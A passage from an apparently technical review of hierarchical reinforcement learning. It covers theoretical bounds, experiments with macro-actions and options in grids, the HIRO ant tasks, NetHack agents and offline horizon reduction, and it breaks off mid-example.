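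- S_low × G × A × H_low² / ε², for learning to reach the subgoals;
- S_high × G × H_high² / ε², for learning which subgoals to choose.

G is the number of subgoals. Only the larger term counts because every episode provides experience for both levels. In the building, with ε = 1 and constants left out, the lower level's term is 40,000 and the higher level's is 160,000. The flat learner's is 400 million. If the lower level had to learn every room separately, its term would be 4 million, so shorter horizons lower the bound even without reuse.

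These are lower bounds, however, and Robert and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve the hierarchical one. It is probably too low, because a small flaw in how the agent crosses a room is repeated in all 20 rooms, and the formula does not include the accumulated error.

They also compared a hierarchical form of Q-learning with flat Q-learning in mazes of 4 to 1,024 rooms. They updated the higher level only when the agent had reached its subgoal, so that it would not learn from the lower level's failures. With 4 or 16 identical rooms, the hierarchy made little difference, but its advantage grew with the size of the maze. When the mazes contained four different room layouts, the hierarchical learner needed more experience, most noticeably in the small mazes. Its lower level saw only the position within a room, which built in the assumption that rooms were interchangeable.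 The flat learner lacked this assumption and used one-step backups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hierarchy.

### Guarantees for learning both levels

An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm succeeds within a given amount of experience. *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024) gives one in which regret is the sum of a term for choosing among options and a term for learning them. Over K episodes, the second term is proportional to

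H_O^(3/2) × √(OSAK)

where O is the number of options and H_O the length of the longest one. The same formula for a flat learner would have the full episode length H in place of H_O and no factor O. Learning the options is therefore cheap when they are few and much shorter than the task. With four options of ten steps in a task of 200 steps, this term is about 2% of the flat regret. The agent must still pay the first term, for learning when to use them.

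Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, analyse an algorithm that learns both levels in parallel and decides for itself when it has seen enough. In their setting all subproblems follow the same rules and differ only in their local rewards. When the total reward is at most 1 and the agent has a goal to reach, their bound on the number of episodes is proportional to

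S_low × A × H_low² × H_high² / ε²

The bound for the corresponding flat algorithm is larger by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, which is 100 in the building. The horizon factors are again the same for both bounds, because H_low × H_high is the length of the episode. The entire reduction therefore comes from reuse, as in Wen and colleagues' result.

For general rewards, the hierarchical bound grows with H_low⁴ and H_high⁶, whereas the flat bound grows with the fourth power of the full episode length. The hierarchical bound is smaller only if the number of high-level states exceeds the square of the number of high-level decisions. In the building example, there are 100 rooms as high-level states and 20 high-level decisions per episode, so the hierarchical bound is four times the flat one.

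| Result for the building | Flat | Hierarchical | Flat ÷ hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, state factor in the regret bound | 2,500 | 29 | 86 |
| Robert and colleagues, minimum episodes | 4 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 2,500 |
| Jonsson and colleagues, sufficient episodes, sparse reward | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁶ | 100 |
| Jonsson and colleagues, sufficient episodes, general reward | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 0.25 |

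Jonsson and colleagues also need two conditions to ensure that progress on the subproblems helps the higher level. One is that any nearly optimal policy for a subproblem must end in nearly the same places as the optimal one. This can fail if a subproblem rewards the agent only for collecting a treasure, and the agent can do so equally well whether it finishes at the north or the south side of the room. The lower level might switch between the two as it learns, so the higher level could not predict where the agent would end up. Rewarding the agent for reaching a particular exit avoids this. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the best policy the hierarchy allows, which may be permanently worse than the best policy overall.

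The number of options limits the benefit as well. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that the data needed by a higher level that decides every n steps is proportional to

(states × goals × options) / ((1 − γⁿ)³ ε²)

The estimate for a flat learner uses the number of primitive actions instead of the number of options, and γ instead of γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, n = 10 and four options, the higher level needs about 870 times less data than a flat learner with four actions. But if the options have to cover every possible sequence of ten primitive actions, there are about a million of them, and the higher level needs 300 times more data than the flat learner, not counting the data needed to train the lower level.

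Options can also be reused across tasks. Klissarov and colleagues point out that most methods with guarantees about the quality of their options find them in a single optimisation before learning begins. The time spent on that step has to be recovered over later tasks, as in the maze where prepared options saved time only from the 24th goal onwards. But options that are ideal for one task can severely slow learning in another, so the later tasks must be similar enough for the options to remain useful.

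## Small experiments with macro-actions and options

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of options on value propagation from their effect on exploration, using grids small enough to inspect every value the agent learns.

### Running to the wall

McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997), in *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in an empty square grid, about ten cells on a side, with a reward only at the goal. Besides moving one cell at a time, the agent could choose to run up, down, left or right until it reached a wall or the goal. These runs, called macro-actions in the paper, are options in the sense that Sutton and colleagues defined two years later.

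The agent used one-step backups for its primitive actions and the longer option backup for its runs. It learned the best route much sooner than flat Q-learning did when the goal was in the top row, but it learned significantly more slowly when the goal was in the centre.

McGovern and colleagues tested how the runs affected exploration by letting two agents choose actions at random in a grid without a goal. The agent with only primitive actions visited all cells equally often, while the agent that could also run spent most of its time along the edges.

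The size of this effect can be calculated for a random agent that picks each of its eight actions equally often on a ten-by-ten grid. Per step, it visits a given cell in the middle of the top row about 1.6 times as often as an agent without runs, but a given central cell only about a fiftieth as often. A run can cross the centre only if it starts in a middle row or column, and earlier runs have usually moved the agent away from those.

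In the experiment, too, the random agent with runs passed a goal in the top row more often than the one without. McGovern and colleagues found the difference statistically significant but too small to explain the large gap in learning speed.

They then tested value propagation separately by holding behaviour fixed. Two learners received the same random walk, which included both single moves and runs, so neither could benefit from better exploration. One updated only the values of single moves, and the other also updated the values of runs.

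By the third arrival at the goal, the flat learner had non-zero values in only three cells. The other learner already had a complete route from the start, with one run to the upper left corner and another along the top row to the goal. Many arrivals later, the flat learner still had no preference among its actions in the starting cell. It learned about as slowly as the one-step learner in the corridor.

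McGovern and colleagues concluded that both effects were significant but propagation seemed larger. The fixed walk is good evidence that runs carry value further than one-step backups do. It doesn't show that an agent needs options for this, because the flat learner in the test used the slowest flat method.

The last experiment used larger grids with randomly scattered obstacles and limited each run to five steps. The agent with runs again learned faster on average. It had trouble in only two grids, where a single narrow path led through the obstacles and runs alone could not bring the agent close to the goal.

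### A comparison with eligibility traces

A year later, in *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, McGovern and Sutton (1998) repeated the analysis in grids and a simulated robot environment. They again found that both effects were significant and value propagation was the larger. In the grid, they also gave the flat learner eligibility traces, a better method that lets one reward update many earlier decisions.

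The agent's values approached the optimal ones faster with traces than with macro-actions and no traces, but the agent learned the optimal policy sooner with macro-actions.

These two findings are compatible because an agent can act well long before all its values are accurate. An agent with four moves and four runs in each of 100 cells has a table of 800 entries, compared with 400 for a flat agent. Most of these entries are for actions it should not take, and it needs only a few to find a good route. In the 1997 experiment, the learner had its two-run route after three arrivals, when its table was still far from complete.

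Macro-actions can also change which states an agent visits, whereas eligibility traces only change how it learns from them. So when macro-actions help an agent find the optimal policy sooner, the cause may be better exploration as well as faster propagation of value estimates. Jain and Precup's *Eligibility Traces for Options* proposes three algorithms that combine traces with temporally extended actions.

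### Learning habits instead of receiving options

In these experiments, the designer supplied the macro-actions. Randlov (1998), in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent form its own while it learned the task. Besides its table of Q-values, the agent kept a much smaller table that recorded, for each pair of actions, how well the second had worked after the first, regardless of the state. It added the values from both tables to choose its next action. If pressing left and then right had often led to reward, the agent became more likely to press right after left in every state.

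The parameter β controlled how strongly these habits influenced the agent, and β = 0 gave an ordinary flat learner. That learner used eligibility traces, so it was a stronger baseline than one-step Q-learning. The table gives the number of primitive actions in each task and the effect of the habits at well-chosen values of β.

| Task | Actions | Effect on learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a bicycle for 1,000 seconds | 9 | roughly halved |
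| Driving round a race track | 9 | from 11.5 to 4.2 blocks of ten attempts |
| Grid worlds with three to five dimensions | 6 to 10 | reduced, fivefold in one grid |
| Crossing a square in any of 36 directions | 36 | from 397 to 2.7 blocks of ten attempts |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 3 | no improvement |

In the three-dimensional grid, the agent learned to repeat one move and to alternate between two others. Together, these patterns formed a direct route to the goal, with five moves in one direction and then three in each of two others.

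Randlov suggests that habits are more useful when there are more actions, because the previous action then carries more information. With 36 equally likely actions, it carries 5.2 bits, compared with 1.6 bits with three. The hill task fits this pattern, but its physics also differs from that of the other tasks, so it can't confirm the explanation on its own.

The agent's habits probably contributed to the 147-fold gain in the task with 36 directions in two ways. First, keeping the same heading takes the agent farther. An agent that takes 0.3-metre steps in random directions typically gets only about 3 metres away in 100 steps, while one that keeps its heading crosses the ten-metre square in 34. Second, the agent could learn a habit quickly, because the second table had only 1,296 entries, compared with 360,000 in the main table, and what it learned in one part of the square applied everywhere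 else. The agent still chose a new primitive action at every step, so its habits did not shorten the path to reward, and the gain is little evidence about the effect of shorter paths.

Habits could also do harm. Large values of β slowed learning, and Randlov warns that the combined values may never settle.

### Four rooms, with and without replay

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether earlier experiments had measured the benefit of options. Many option-discovery programs chose a subgoal, such as a doorway, and then used experience replay to learn how to reach it. Replay also speeds up flat learning, so an agent with new options might improve only because it had replayed its experience.

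Jong and colleagues tested this in a version of the four-room grid that Sutton and colleagues had used. The grid had 104 states, and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. The agent started at a random place in the upper left room and received a reward of 1 at a goal near the lower right corner. It usually took the action with the highest estimated value, but one time in ten it picked at random from all its actions, including any options. They averaged every learning curve over 50 runs.

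The first experiment compared three agents. All of them used ordinary Q-learning for 20 episodes, after which they differed:

- One continued with ordinary Q-learning.
- One received the four doorways as subgoals, learned an option for each by replaying its stored experience, and added these options to its actions.
- One replayed its stored experience in reverse order four times, which took as many updates as learning the four options, and created no options.

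The agent with options improved markedly over ordinary Q-learning. The agent that only replayed its experience improved by the same amount.

An earlier experiment by McGovern and Barto supported the same conclusion. With a fixed number of updates, their agent did better when it used them to learn an option than when it used them to replay experience from the whole task. But it did just as well without the option when it replayed only the experience near the subgoal. Jong and colleagues argue that focusing updates this way matters only when computation is scarce, whereas most studies measure how much experience an agent needs.

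The next experiment was meant to remove replay from the comparison. The agent had the four doorways as subgoals from the first episode but no policies for reaching them, so it had to learn those policies at the same time as the main task. It did much worse than the flat agent in the early episodes, at times needing well over a thousand steps to reach the goal.

### How good options can hide the goal

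Poor doorway policies could have explained that result, so Jong and colleagues gave the next agents optimal policies and varied only when and where the agents could use them.

| Availability of the doorway options | Speed of learning |
|---|---|
| Never | flat baseline |
| Everywhere, from the first episode | slowest of the four |
| Everywhere, after 20 episodes | same as the baseline at first, then a rapid rise to the optimal policy |
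| From the first episode, but not in the goal's room | faster than the baseline |

The options hurt learning because each one ends at a doorway, and every doorway is at least five steps from the goal. All values start at zero, so the agent moves at random until it first finds the goal. Whenever it happens to pick an option in the goal's room, it loses whatever progress it has made toward the goal.

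An agent in a doorway can choose from four primitive actions and three options, and in every other cell it can choose from four of each. Starting from a doorway, it therefore makes five primitive choices in a row with probability 4/7 × (1/2)⁴, or about 1 in 28, and those moves must also take it in the right direction. If the goal were ten moves away, the chance of ten primitive choices in a row would be about 1 in 900. A single unlucky choice likewise undoes many good ones in the resetting chain.

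The agent that received its options late avoided this trap because it had already learned that cells near the goal had higher values than the doorways, so it seldom chose to leave the goal's room. The agent with no options in that room could not accidentally leave it in a single choice. In the other rooms, it still benefited from options that carried it to the next doorway.

Here the agents learned faster with options that were available less often, even though designers usually want a skill to be available wherever it could run.

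### Optimistic starting values

The harm came from searching at random, so more systematic exploration should prevent it. A common method is to start every value estimate at an upper bound on the true value. Trying an action then usually lowers its estimate, which makes untried alternatives look better. An agent that keeps returning to a doorway soon lowers the estimated value of doing so and tries something else.

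Jong and colleagues found that three agents that started with such optimistic values all learned at the same speed. One was flat, one learned its doorway policies during the task, and one had optimal policies from the start. The third agent also had an option that led straight to the goal from anywhere, so it could have solved the task by always choosing that option.

This happens because optimistic initial values also make the agent test the alternatives to a good option. Suppose the agent is five moves from the goal, with γ = 0.9 and moves that always succeed. The option that leads to the goal has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while each untested primitive action still has an estimated value of 1. The agent won't settle on the option until its estimates for all the other actions fall to 0.66 or below. With 104 states and four primitive actions in each, it has 416 such estimates to correct,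 with or without options.

Hauskrecht and colleagues had found that adding options can slow a planner down when its initial values are too high. In the learning experiment, adding options made no difference. The planning result concerns how much computation the planner needs, while the learning result concerns how much experience the learner needs.

### Removing choices

Jong and colleagues then tested two agents that could use only the doorway options, not primitive actions, until they reached the goal's room. There, one agent could use both options and primitive actions, and the other could use only primitive actions.

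The first agent again kept leaving the goal's room by accident and learned slowly. The second learned very quickly, about as fast as the earlier agent that could not use options in the goal's room. The second agent's options could end only in the four doorways, and its primitive actions only in 24 cells in or next to the goal's room, so it had far fewer situations to learn about than an agent that could stop in any of 104 cells.

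Removing primitive actions from some rooms also makes it possible to combine options with optimistic values, because the agent cannot waste time testing those actions there. This fits later proofs by Fruit and Lazaric that options can improve the guarantee for an optimistic learner that chooses only among options.

The restriction worked because the designer knew which room contained the goal. An agent without that knowledge would have to explore all four rooms first, doing most of the exploration that the restriction was meant to avoid. Jong and colleagues suggest that discovered options may instead help through generalisation. For example, an agent that has searched several empty rooms might learn to walk straight through similar ones.

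### Why the conclusions differ

McGovern and Sutton concluded that options help mainly by propagating value, while Jong and colleagues concluded that options often add nothing or do harm. The two groups disagree mostly because they made different comparisons.

The flat learners in the 1997 and 1998 experiments used one-step backups or traces. The flat learner in 2008 could replay everything it had stored over 20 episodes, four times and in reverse order, so options had less delay to remove.

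Timing may also have made options look less useful in the replay experiment. If the first 20 episodes averaged 200 steps, the agent had stored 4,000 steps, or nearly ten for every state-action pair. Four passes over that much experience could bring a flat agent close to the best policy, which options cannot improve on. The matching curves therefore show that replay was enough at that stage, but leave open what options would have added when the agent had less experience.

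The experiments that gave the agent options from the start agree more closely. In both the 1997 and 2008 experiments, the harmful options were those that ended in the wrong places for the task. Jong and colleagues also accept that options can reduce the number of backups an agent needs, especially later in learning. They object that this benefit is easy to get in other ways and comes too late to help an agent that has not yet found the reward.

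Small grids suit these experiments because the researcher can inspect every value, repeat each run many times and change one feature at a time. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists, and a single counterexample can refute the claim that correct options never slow learning. They are much less informative about how large each effect would be in a longer task.

Crossing the four rooms takes roughly 20 moves. With the step size of 0.3 that Jong and colleagues used, a one-step learner on a straight path of that length needs about 66 walks before the first cell has half its final value. On a path of 1,000 moves it would need about 3,300, so options could save many more walks. The potential harm from options also grows with distance. If the goal were 20 moves from the nearest doorway, the chance of choosing 20 primitive actions in a row would be about 1 in 900,000.

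A table of 104 states also makes replay unusually effective. The agent can replay its entire history in a fraction of a second, and each update changes only the intended entry. A neural network that learns from camera images has neither advantage, so replay may not match options as easily with such a network. Later experiments with simulated robots tested similar explanations under those conditions.

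## Tests of hierarchy in simulated robots and games

In the late 2010s, researchers combined hierarchy with neural networks and reported that agents needed much less experience to learn. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, trained agents with one, two and three levels to control a pendulum, reach with a robot arm and walk a four-legged robot through rooms. Agents with two levels outperformed those with one in every task, and agents with three outperformed those with two. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, reported that hierarchical agents needed 3 to 5 times fewer interactions with the environment on navigation tasks.

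That figure is dated because it compares hierarchical agents with the flat agents of 2017. Those flat agents already used hindsight replay, which lets an agent learn from goals it reached by accident. But they learned with Q-learning or a version of it for continuous actions, and both normally use one-step backups. Longer returns or better exploration might have produced the same improvement without hierarchy.

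A year earlier, Durugkar, Dernbach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Macro-Actions*, had tried to distinguish the two explanations using Atari games. They gave a deep Q-network extra macro-actions of three or five button presses. In six of seven games, the network with at least one of four sets of macro-actions scored higher after 50 million frames than the flat network did after 100 million. However, three of the six leads were under 2%.

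Macro-actions made of random button presses helped little. Durugkar and colleagues expected random sequences to explore well, so they concluded that the useful macro-actions probably worked by propagating value faster. The comparison doesn't settle this, because a random sequence of five presses also carries reward back over five steps, and if the presses cancel out, it takes the agent nowhere new.

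### Four explanations for one success

Nachum and colleagues designed a more careful test with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Its primitive actions are joint torques. In AntMaze, the ant had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, and in AntPush, it had to push a block aside before it could reach its target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it had to push a small block to a target position.

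The main hierarchical agent, HIRO, had two levels. Every ten steps, the higher level chose a position for the ant to reach, and the lower level received a larger penalty the further the ant was from that position. After 10 million steps, HIRO performed well on these tasks on average across five runs with different random seeds. Flat agents had made almost no progress, even with n-step returns.

The researchers collected four explanations for this gap. Two concern how long the higher level's decisions last, and two concern what those decisions mean.

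| | Learning from experience | Gathering experience |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions last longer | Reward passes back over fewer decisions | Persistent movement carries the ant further |
| Actions mean more | A target position predicts reward better than a joint torque does | Random target positions lead to more useful experience than random torques |

Keeping to one direction for several steps matters because random moves tend to cancel out, as in Randlov's task with 36 directions. Over 100 steps, a walker who picks a new random direction every ten steps typically ends up about three times as far from the start as one who picks a new direction at every step.

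In HIRO, one number normally sets both how long the higher level keeps a target and how many steps its backups cover. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. In AntMaze and AntPush, the agent needed backups longer than one step to solve the task properly. Lengthening the backups further brought no consistent gain in any task.

Keeping each target for longer during exploration tended to help in every task except AntMaze. But an agent that chose a new target at every step often still made progress where the flat agents had made almost none, so the time spent on each target explained only part of the gap.

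### A flat agent with hierarchical experience

To separate learning from exploration, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. In each of the shadow agent's training batches, 70% of the data came from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. The shadow agent chose joint torques directly, so if target positions were much easier to learn from than torques, it should have fallen behind even with good data.

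It performed about as well in three of the four tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze. It needed n-step returns to reach this performance, most clearly in AntMaze and AntPush, the same two tasks where HIRO had needed backups longer than one step. Three-step returns worked best.

In the corridor, three-step returns shorten the path to reward by a factor of three, and ten-step decisions by a factor of ten. If path length had been the main obstacle for the ant, HIRO should have kept a clear lead over the shadow agent. It had little or no lead, which suggests that lengthening the backups modestly was enough.

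The shadow agent could learn from successful attempts that a flat agent had been unable to produce. Its results show that a flat learner can use good experience, but not that it can find such experience by itself. Flat agents that used n-step returns without help from HIRO had failed, so they probably did not explore well enough.

### Flat agents that explore persistently

Nachum and colleagues then built two flat agents that borrowed only the exploration from hierarchical methods. Both used three-step returns.

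Explore & Exploit trains two flat policies, one to earn the task's reward and one to reach target positions. Every few steps, the agent picks the reward-seeking policy with probability 0.8 or the goal-reaching policy with probability 0.2, and that policy controls the ant until the next draw. The targets come from a random process, so no higher level learns which ones are useful. Both policies learn from all the experience.

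Switching Ensemble is even simpler. It trains five policies on the task's reward and, at regular intervals, picks one at random to control the ant. Because the policies differ, the ant tries several consistent ways of behaving instead of making small random changes to one.

The table shows how the flat agents compared with HIRO.

| Task | Shadow agent | Explore & Exploit | Switching Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
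| AntMaze | slightly worse | similar | similar |
| AntPush | similar | similar | worse |
| AntBlock | similar | similar | similar |
| AntBlockMaze | similar | worse | similar |

On every task, at least one of the two exploration methods brought a flat agent close to HIRO. Keeping the same policy in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of hierarchy's benefit on these tasks came from exploration, and that faster learning helped only as much as n-step returns could. Jong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about experience replay in the four rooms.

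Explore & Exploit still relies heavily on hierarchy. Its goal-reaching policy is in effect a lower level whose goals are set by a random higher level, and the designers chose positions on the floor as the kind of goal to use. The experiment removed the learned choice of subgoals, which the ant mostly did not need.

Neither flat method worked well when the researchers merged its separate policies into one network with several outputs. The same change also lowered HIRO's performance. Some of the apparent benefit of hierarchy may therefore come from using separate networks for different jobs.

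Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tried. They studied only two-level agents whose higher level acts at fixed intervals, and did not test whether skills learned on one task help with another. They also note that sparser rewards or more complex environments might require other exploration methods.

### Hierarchy over billions of steps

Ten million steps is a short training run by current standards. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) found that flat agents could solve all the standard layouts of PointMaze, a popular set of simulated mazes, with enough training. A hierarchical agent may therefore outperform a flat one on such a maze only because the experiment stopped early.

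Hierarchical agents had seldom trained for billions of steps because their software was slow. On NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful run takes tens of thousands of steps, four earlier hierarchical programs processed between 55 and 1,200 steps per second, compared with 50,000 for a flat agent. At 1,200 steps per second, training for 30 billion steps would take more than nine months. Scalable Option Learning, or SOL, reaches 43,000 steps per second by putting all its policies into one network and updating them together.

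SOL has a controller that picks an option and decides how long to run it, up to 128 steps. Each option has a reward of its own. In NetHack one option earned reward for raising the game score and the other for regaining health, while the controller earned reward only for the score. This gives the agent prior knowledge, so Henaff and colleagues compared it with three others:

- a flat agent with the score as its only reward;
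- a flat agent rewarded for a weighted sum of score and health;
- a hierarchical agent whose options also pursued only the score.

All of them used PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps, with multi-step returns. The flat agents therefore already used the multi-step returns that Nachum and colleagues had found important for learning.

After 30 billion steps in NetHack, a flat agent, a flat agent with the extra rewards, and a hierarchical agent without them had similar average scores over five seeds. SOL, which combined hierarchy with the extra rewards, had a higher average score that was still rising.

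Smaller tasks showed the same pattern. In ZombieHorde, the agent faces more zombies than it can fight at once and must retreat to a temple to heal. A full recovery can take over 100 steps and earns no score. The other agents stalled at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. In TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps to collect gold and then reach a staircase. SOL came close to the maximum of 28 points, while the others scored 20 to 23.

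The designers also built a G-shaped maze in which the agent starts near the goal but behind a wall. The reward is the reduction in distance to the goal, so the right route loses reward before it gains any. SOL, with an option for moving in each of four directions, succeeded about 70% of the time, while the other methods never succeeded.

Henaff and colleagues describe ZombieHorde and TreasureDash as tests of credit assignment, but options also change exploration in both. A health option can keep the agent in the temple long enough to discover that healed agents win more fights, whereas a flat agent must first make dozens of unrewarded moves in a row. In the G-maze, an option for moving in one direction carries the agent away from the wall. The comparison controls for the extra rewards but not for the persistence of options.

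The discount factor may have widened the gap in ZombieHorde. All agents used γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, about the length of one full recovery. In the code that Henaff and colleagues print, the controller appears to discount once per decision instead of once per step, so with long options it would discount distant rewards much less than a flat agent does. Discounting is unlikely to explain the result in TreasureDash, where a reward at the last possible step still keeps two-thirds of its value.

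A designer does not have to specify the rewards for the options. In a test on ZombieHorde and TreasureDash, SOL kept the task reward for one option and trained the others to behave in recognisably different ways. This version learned more slowly but reached a similar final performance. Henaff and colleagues say they designed SOL for settings where experience is plentiful, not to make the most of limited data.

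### The discount-factor test in NetHack

Matthews and colleagues extended SOL in 2026. In their method, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces, the controller sets a weight for each of several reward functions, and the lower level pursues the weighted sum for a chosen number of steps.

They also changed the main reward to one for revealing new parts of the dungeon map, because an agent can raise its NetHack score indefinitely by killing weak enemies on the first level. The controller could combine this map reward with rewards for climbing back to an earlier level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience points.

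Each agent trained for 40 billion steps, with five seeds. The new method learned more slowly than the flat agents and SOL at first, overtook them at about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher return. Klissarov and colleagues name faster learning as a benefit of hierarchy, but in NetHack the new method's benefit was a better final policy.

The agents also explored the dungeon differently. The plain flat agent entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch near the top, in fewer than half of its episodes, probably because it always went down and never went back up to find an entrance it had missed. A flat agent with an added reward for climbing went there far more often but seldom reached the Oracle, a landmark deeper in the main branch. Only the agent trained with the new method visited both regularly. It also found a third branch about twice as often as the next best agent.

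Matthews and colleagues varied the discount factor γ, in runs of 8 billion steps, to test whether the hierarchical agent did better because it reasoned further ahead. The flat agent's return improved steadily as γ rose to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, so distant rewards matter in NetHack. At higher values its performance collapsed, probably because the estimates became too noisy.

They then varied the controller's γ and kept the lower level's at 0.999. If the controller helped by planning over long periods, a short horizon should have removed its advantage, but its γ made little difference. With the controller's γ close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent still beat the flat agent with γ = 0.9995. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes just after a 128-step option is discounted to 28% of its value, so this controller gave little weight to rewards beyond its longest option.

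Matthews and colleagues therefore credit exploration. They describe the controller as an automatic way to tune bonus rewards that can also change them during an episode. Even fixed weights were impractical to tune by hand, because three candidate values for each of four bonuses give 81 combinations, and each needs several runs of billions of steps. In line with this explanation, the new method generally improved as the researchers added reward functions, while SOL got worse.

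The test does not rule out other explanations. The lower level kept an effective horizon of 1,000 steps throughout, and its reward mixture included the map reward, so long-term reasoning could have happened at that level. The discount factor also controls how far ahead an agent's values reach, not how quickly reward information spreads back to earlier steps. A controller with a short horizon may still learn faster because it makes fewer decisions within that horizon.

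The flat agent in NetHack also had some macro-actions. With the full set of keys, an agent can type a number before a command and, for example, wait 99 turns in three key presses. This shortens the path to reward for every agent and leaves less for hierarchy to improve. Matthews and colleagues did not train a flat agent on the hierarchical agent's experience, the test that gave the most direct evidence for exploration in the ant tasks.

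### Flat agents in very long games

The best-known case against the need for hierarchy is OpenAI Five, a flat system that defeated the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In this video game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, or 7.5 times per second, and so made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game.

OpenAI (2018) wrote during the project that researchers, including its own, had generally believed such long horizons would require fundamentally new advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. The team instead used a scaled-up version of PPO, a flat method, and raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. With this change, a future reward lost half its weight over five minutes instead of 46 seconds.

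Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether the agent could use a long horizon. They continued training a skilled agent, which had an effective horizon of three minutes, with different values of γ. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting version, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes (12 minutes is 5,400 decisions).

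In mid-2018, OpenAI Five trained by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. Training ran for 180 days over ten months, and each update used between one and three million time steps. Afterwards, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

OpenAI Five, however, earned rewards for gathering resources and killing opponents as well as for winning, so its reward was not sparse. When OpenAI rewarded an earlier one-against-one agent only for winning or losing, training took about ten times as long and the agent ended up less skilled. OpenAI also scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy, and encouraged exploration by randomly assigning heroes to parts of the map early in each training game. A hero confined to one area gathers more consistent experience, as does the ant that keeps one target for several steps.

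*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) notes that AlphaStar, which mastered the strategy game StarCraft II that year, also used primitive actions. Both systems show that flat learning can handle thousands of decisions given enough experience and frequent rewards. Neither had a hierarchical counterpart of the same size, so we can't tell from them how much experience a hierarchy would have saved.

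### Other recent comparisons

Newer studies still report advantages for hierarchy, often over standard flat methods. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) compared PPO with Option-Critic, which learns its options from the task's reward. The two learned about equally fast in a single room with small obstacles (p = 0.45), but Option-Critic learned about twice as fast in a four-room maze (p = 0.036). Since Henaff and colleagues found no gain from hierarchy with the task reward alone, such an advantage may depend on the task or on how long the agents train.

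In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues compared flat and hierarchical versions of SAC, a method that rewards an agent for varied behaviour. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the hierarchical version succeeded more often, covered the area more efficiently and learned faster. Its lower level also earned a reward at each step for approaching its subgoal. Comparing it with ordinary flat SAC does not establish whether the gain came from that extra guidance, from persistent exploration or from a shorter path to reward.

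Of these studies, the work on SOL comes closest to showing under controlled conditions that hierarchy helps, since its flat agents had multi-step returns and access to the same extra rewards. However, they lacked persistent exploration like that of Explore & Exploit. Training on a fixed dataset removes exploration from the comparison. Hierarchical methods still do better in that setting, and *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) argues that this casts doubt on exploration and multi-step rewards as the full explanation for their advantage.

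## Learning from large fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, every method in a comparison can train on the same recorded data, so none can gain by exploring better. Better exploration was the main explanation for hierarchy's success in the ant tasks. If a shorter path to reward still helps offline, it must help the agent learn from the data or act on what it has learned.

An offline agent that overrates an action cannot discover the mistake by trying it, as an online agent soon would. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the actions in the data.

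### A thousand times more data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) examined whether flat methods could solve long tasks given enough data. It used four of the robot tasks on which Jeon and Lee later tested DCRL: the eight cubes, the puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and the giant humanoid maze. For each task, scripts generated up to a billion steps in which the robot moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places. The agent had to learn from this data how to reach any given goal.

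The researchers removed other sources of difficulty where they could. They gave the agent exact positions instead of camera images and dropped test goals that would have required it to go far beyond its data. They then trained four standard flat methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps.

One of these methods was SAC+BC, which is SAC with an added penalty for straying from the recorded actions. On the 20-button puzzle, its success rates for the four dataset sizes were 17%, 19%, 19% and 16%. It usually solved the first of the five test goals and never solved the other four. On the eight-cube task, all four methods scored zero at every dataset size.

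Larger networks didn't solve the problem either. A 591-million-parameter version of SAC+BC took eight days to train and did better on some tasks, but it still failed with the cubes. The researchers also tried other architectures, larger batches and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked as well across the tasks as shortening the horizon.

The same flat methods generally improved with more data when the tasks had only two cubes or 16 buttons. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the data were adequate and the long horizon was the problem. But adding buttons increases the number of possible configurations as well as the length of the path. A puzzle with 16 lights has 65,536 configurations and one with 24 has 16.8 million, while a billion recorded steps contain only about 10 million button presses. An agent in the larger puzzle must therefore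 also handle configurations it has never seen.

### How errors build up along the path

Park and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to bootstrapping. Suppose a neural network learns the values in the 100-cell corridor without discounting, so the true value of every cell is 1. Suppose also that training error leaves each estimate 0.01 above its target.

1. The target for cell 100 is the actual reward of 1, so its estimate is 1.01.
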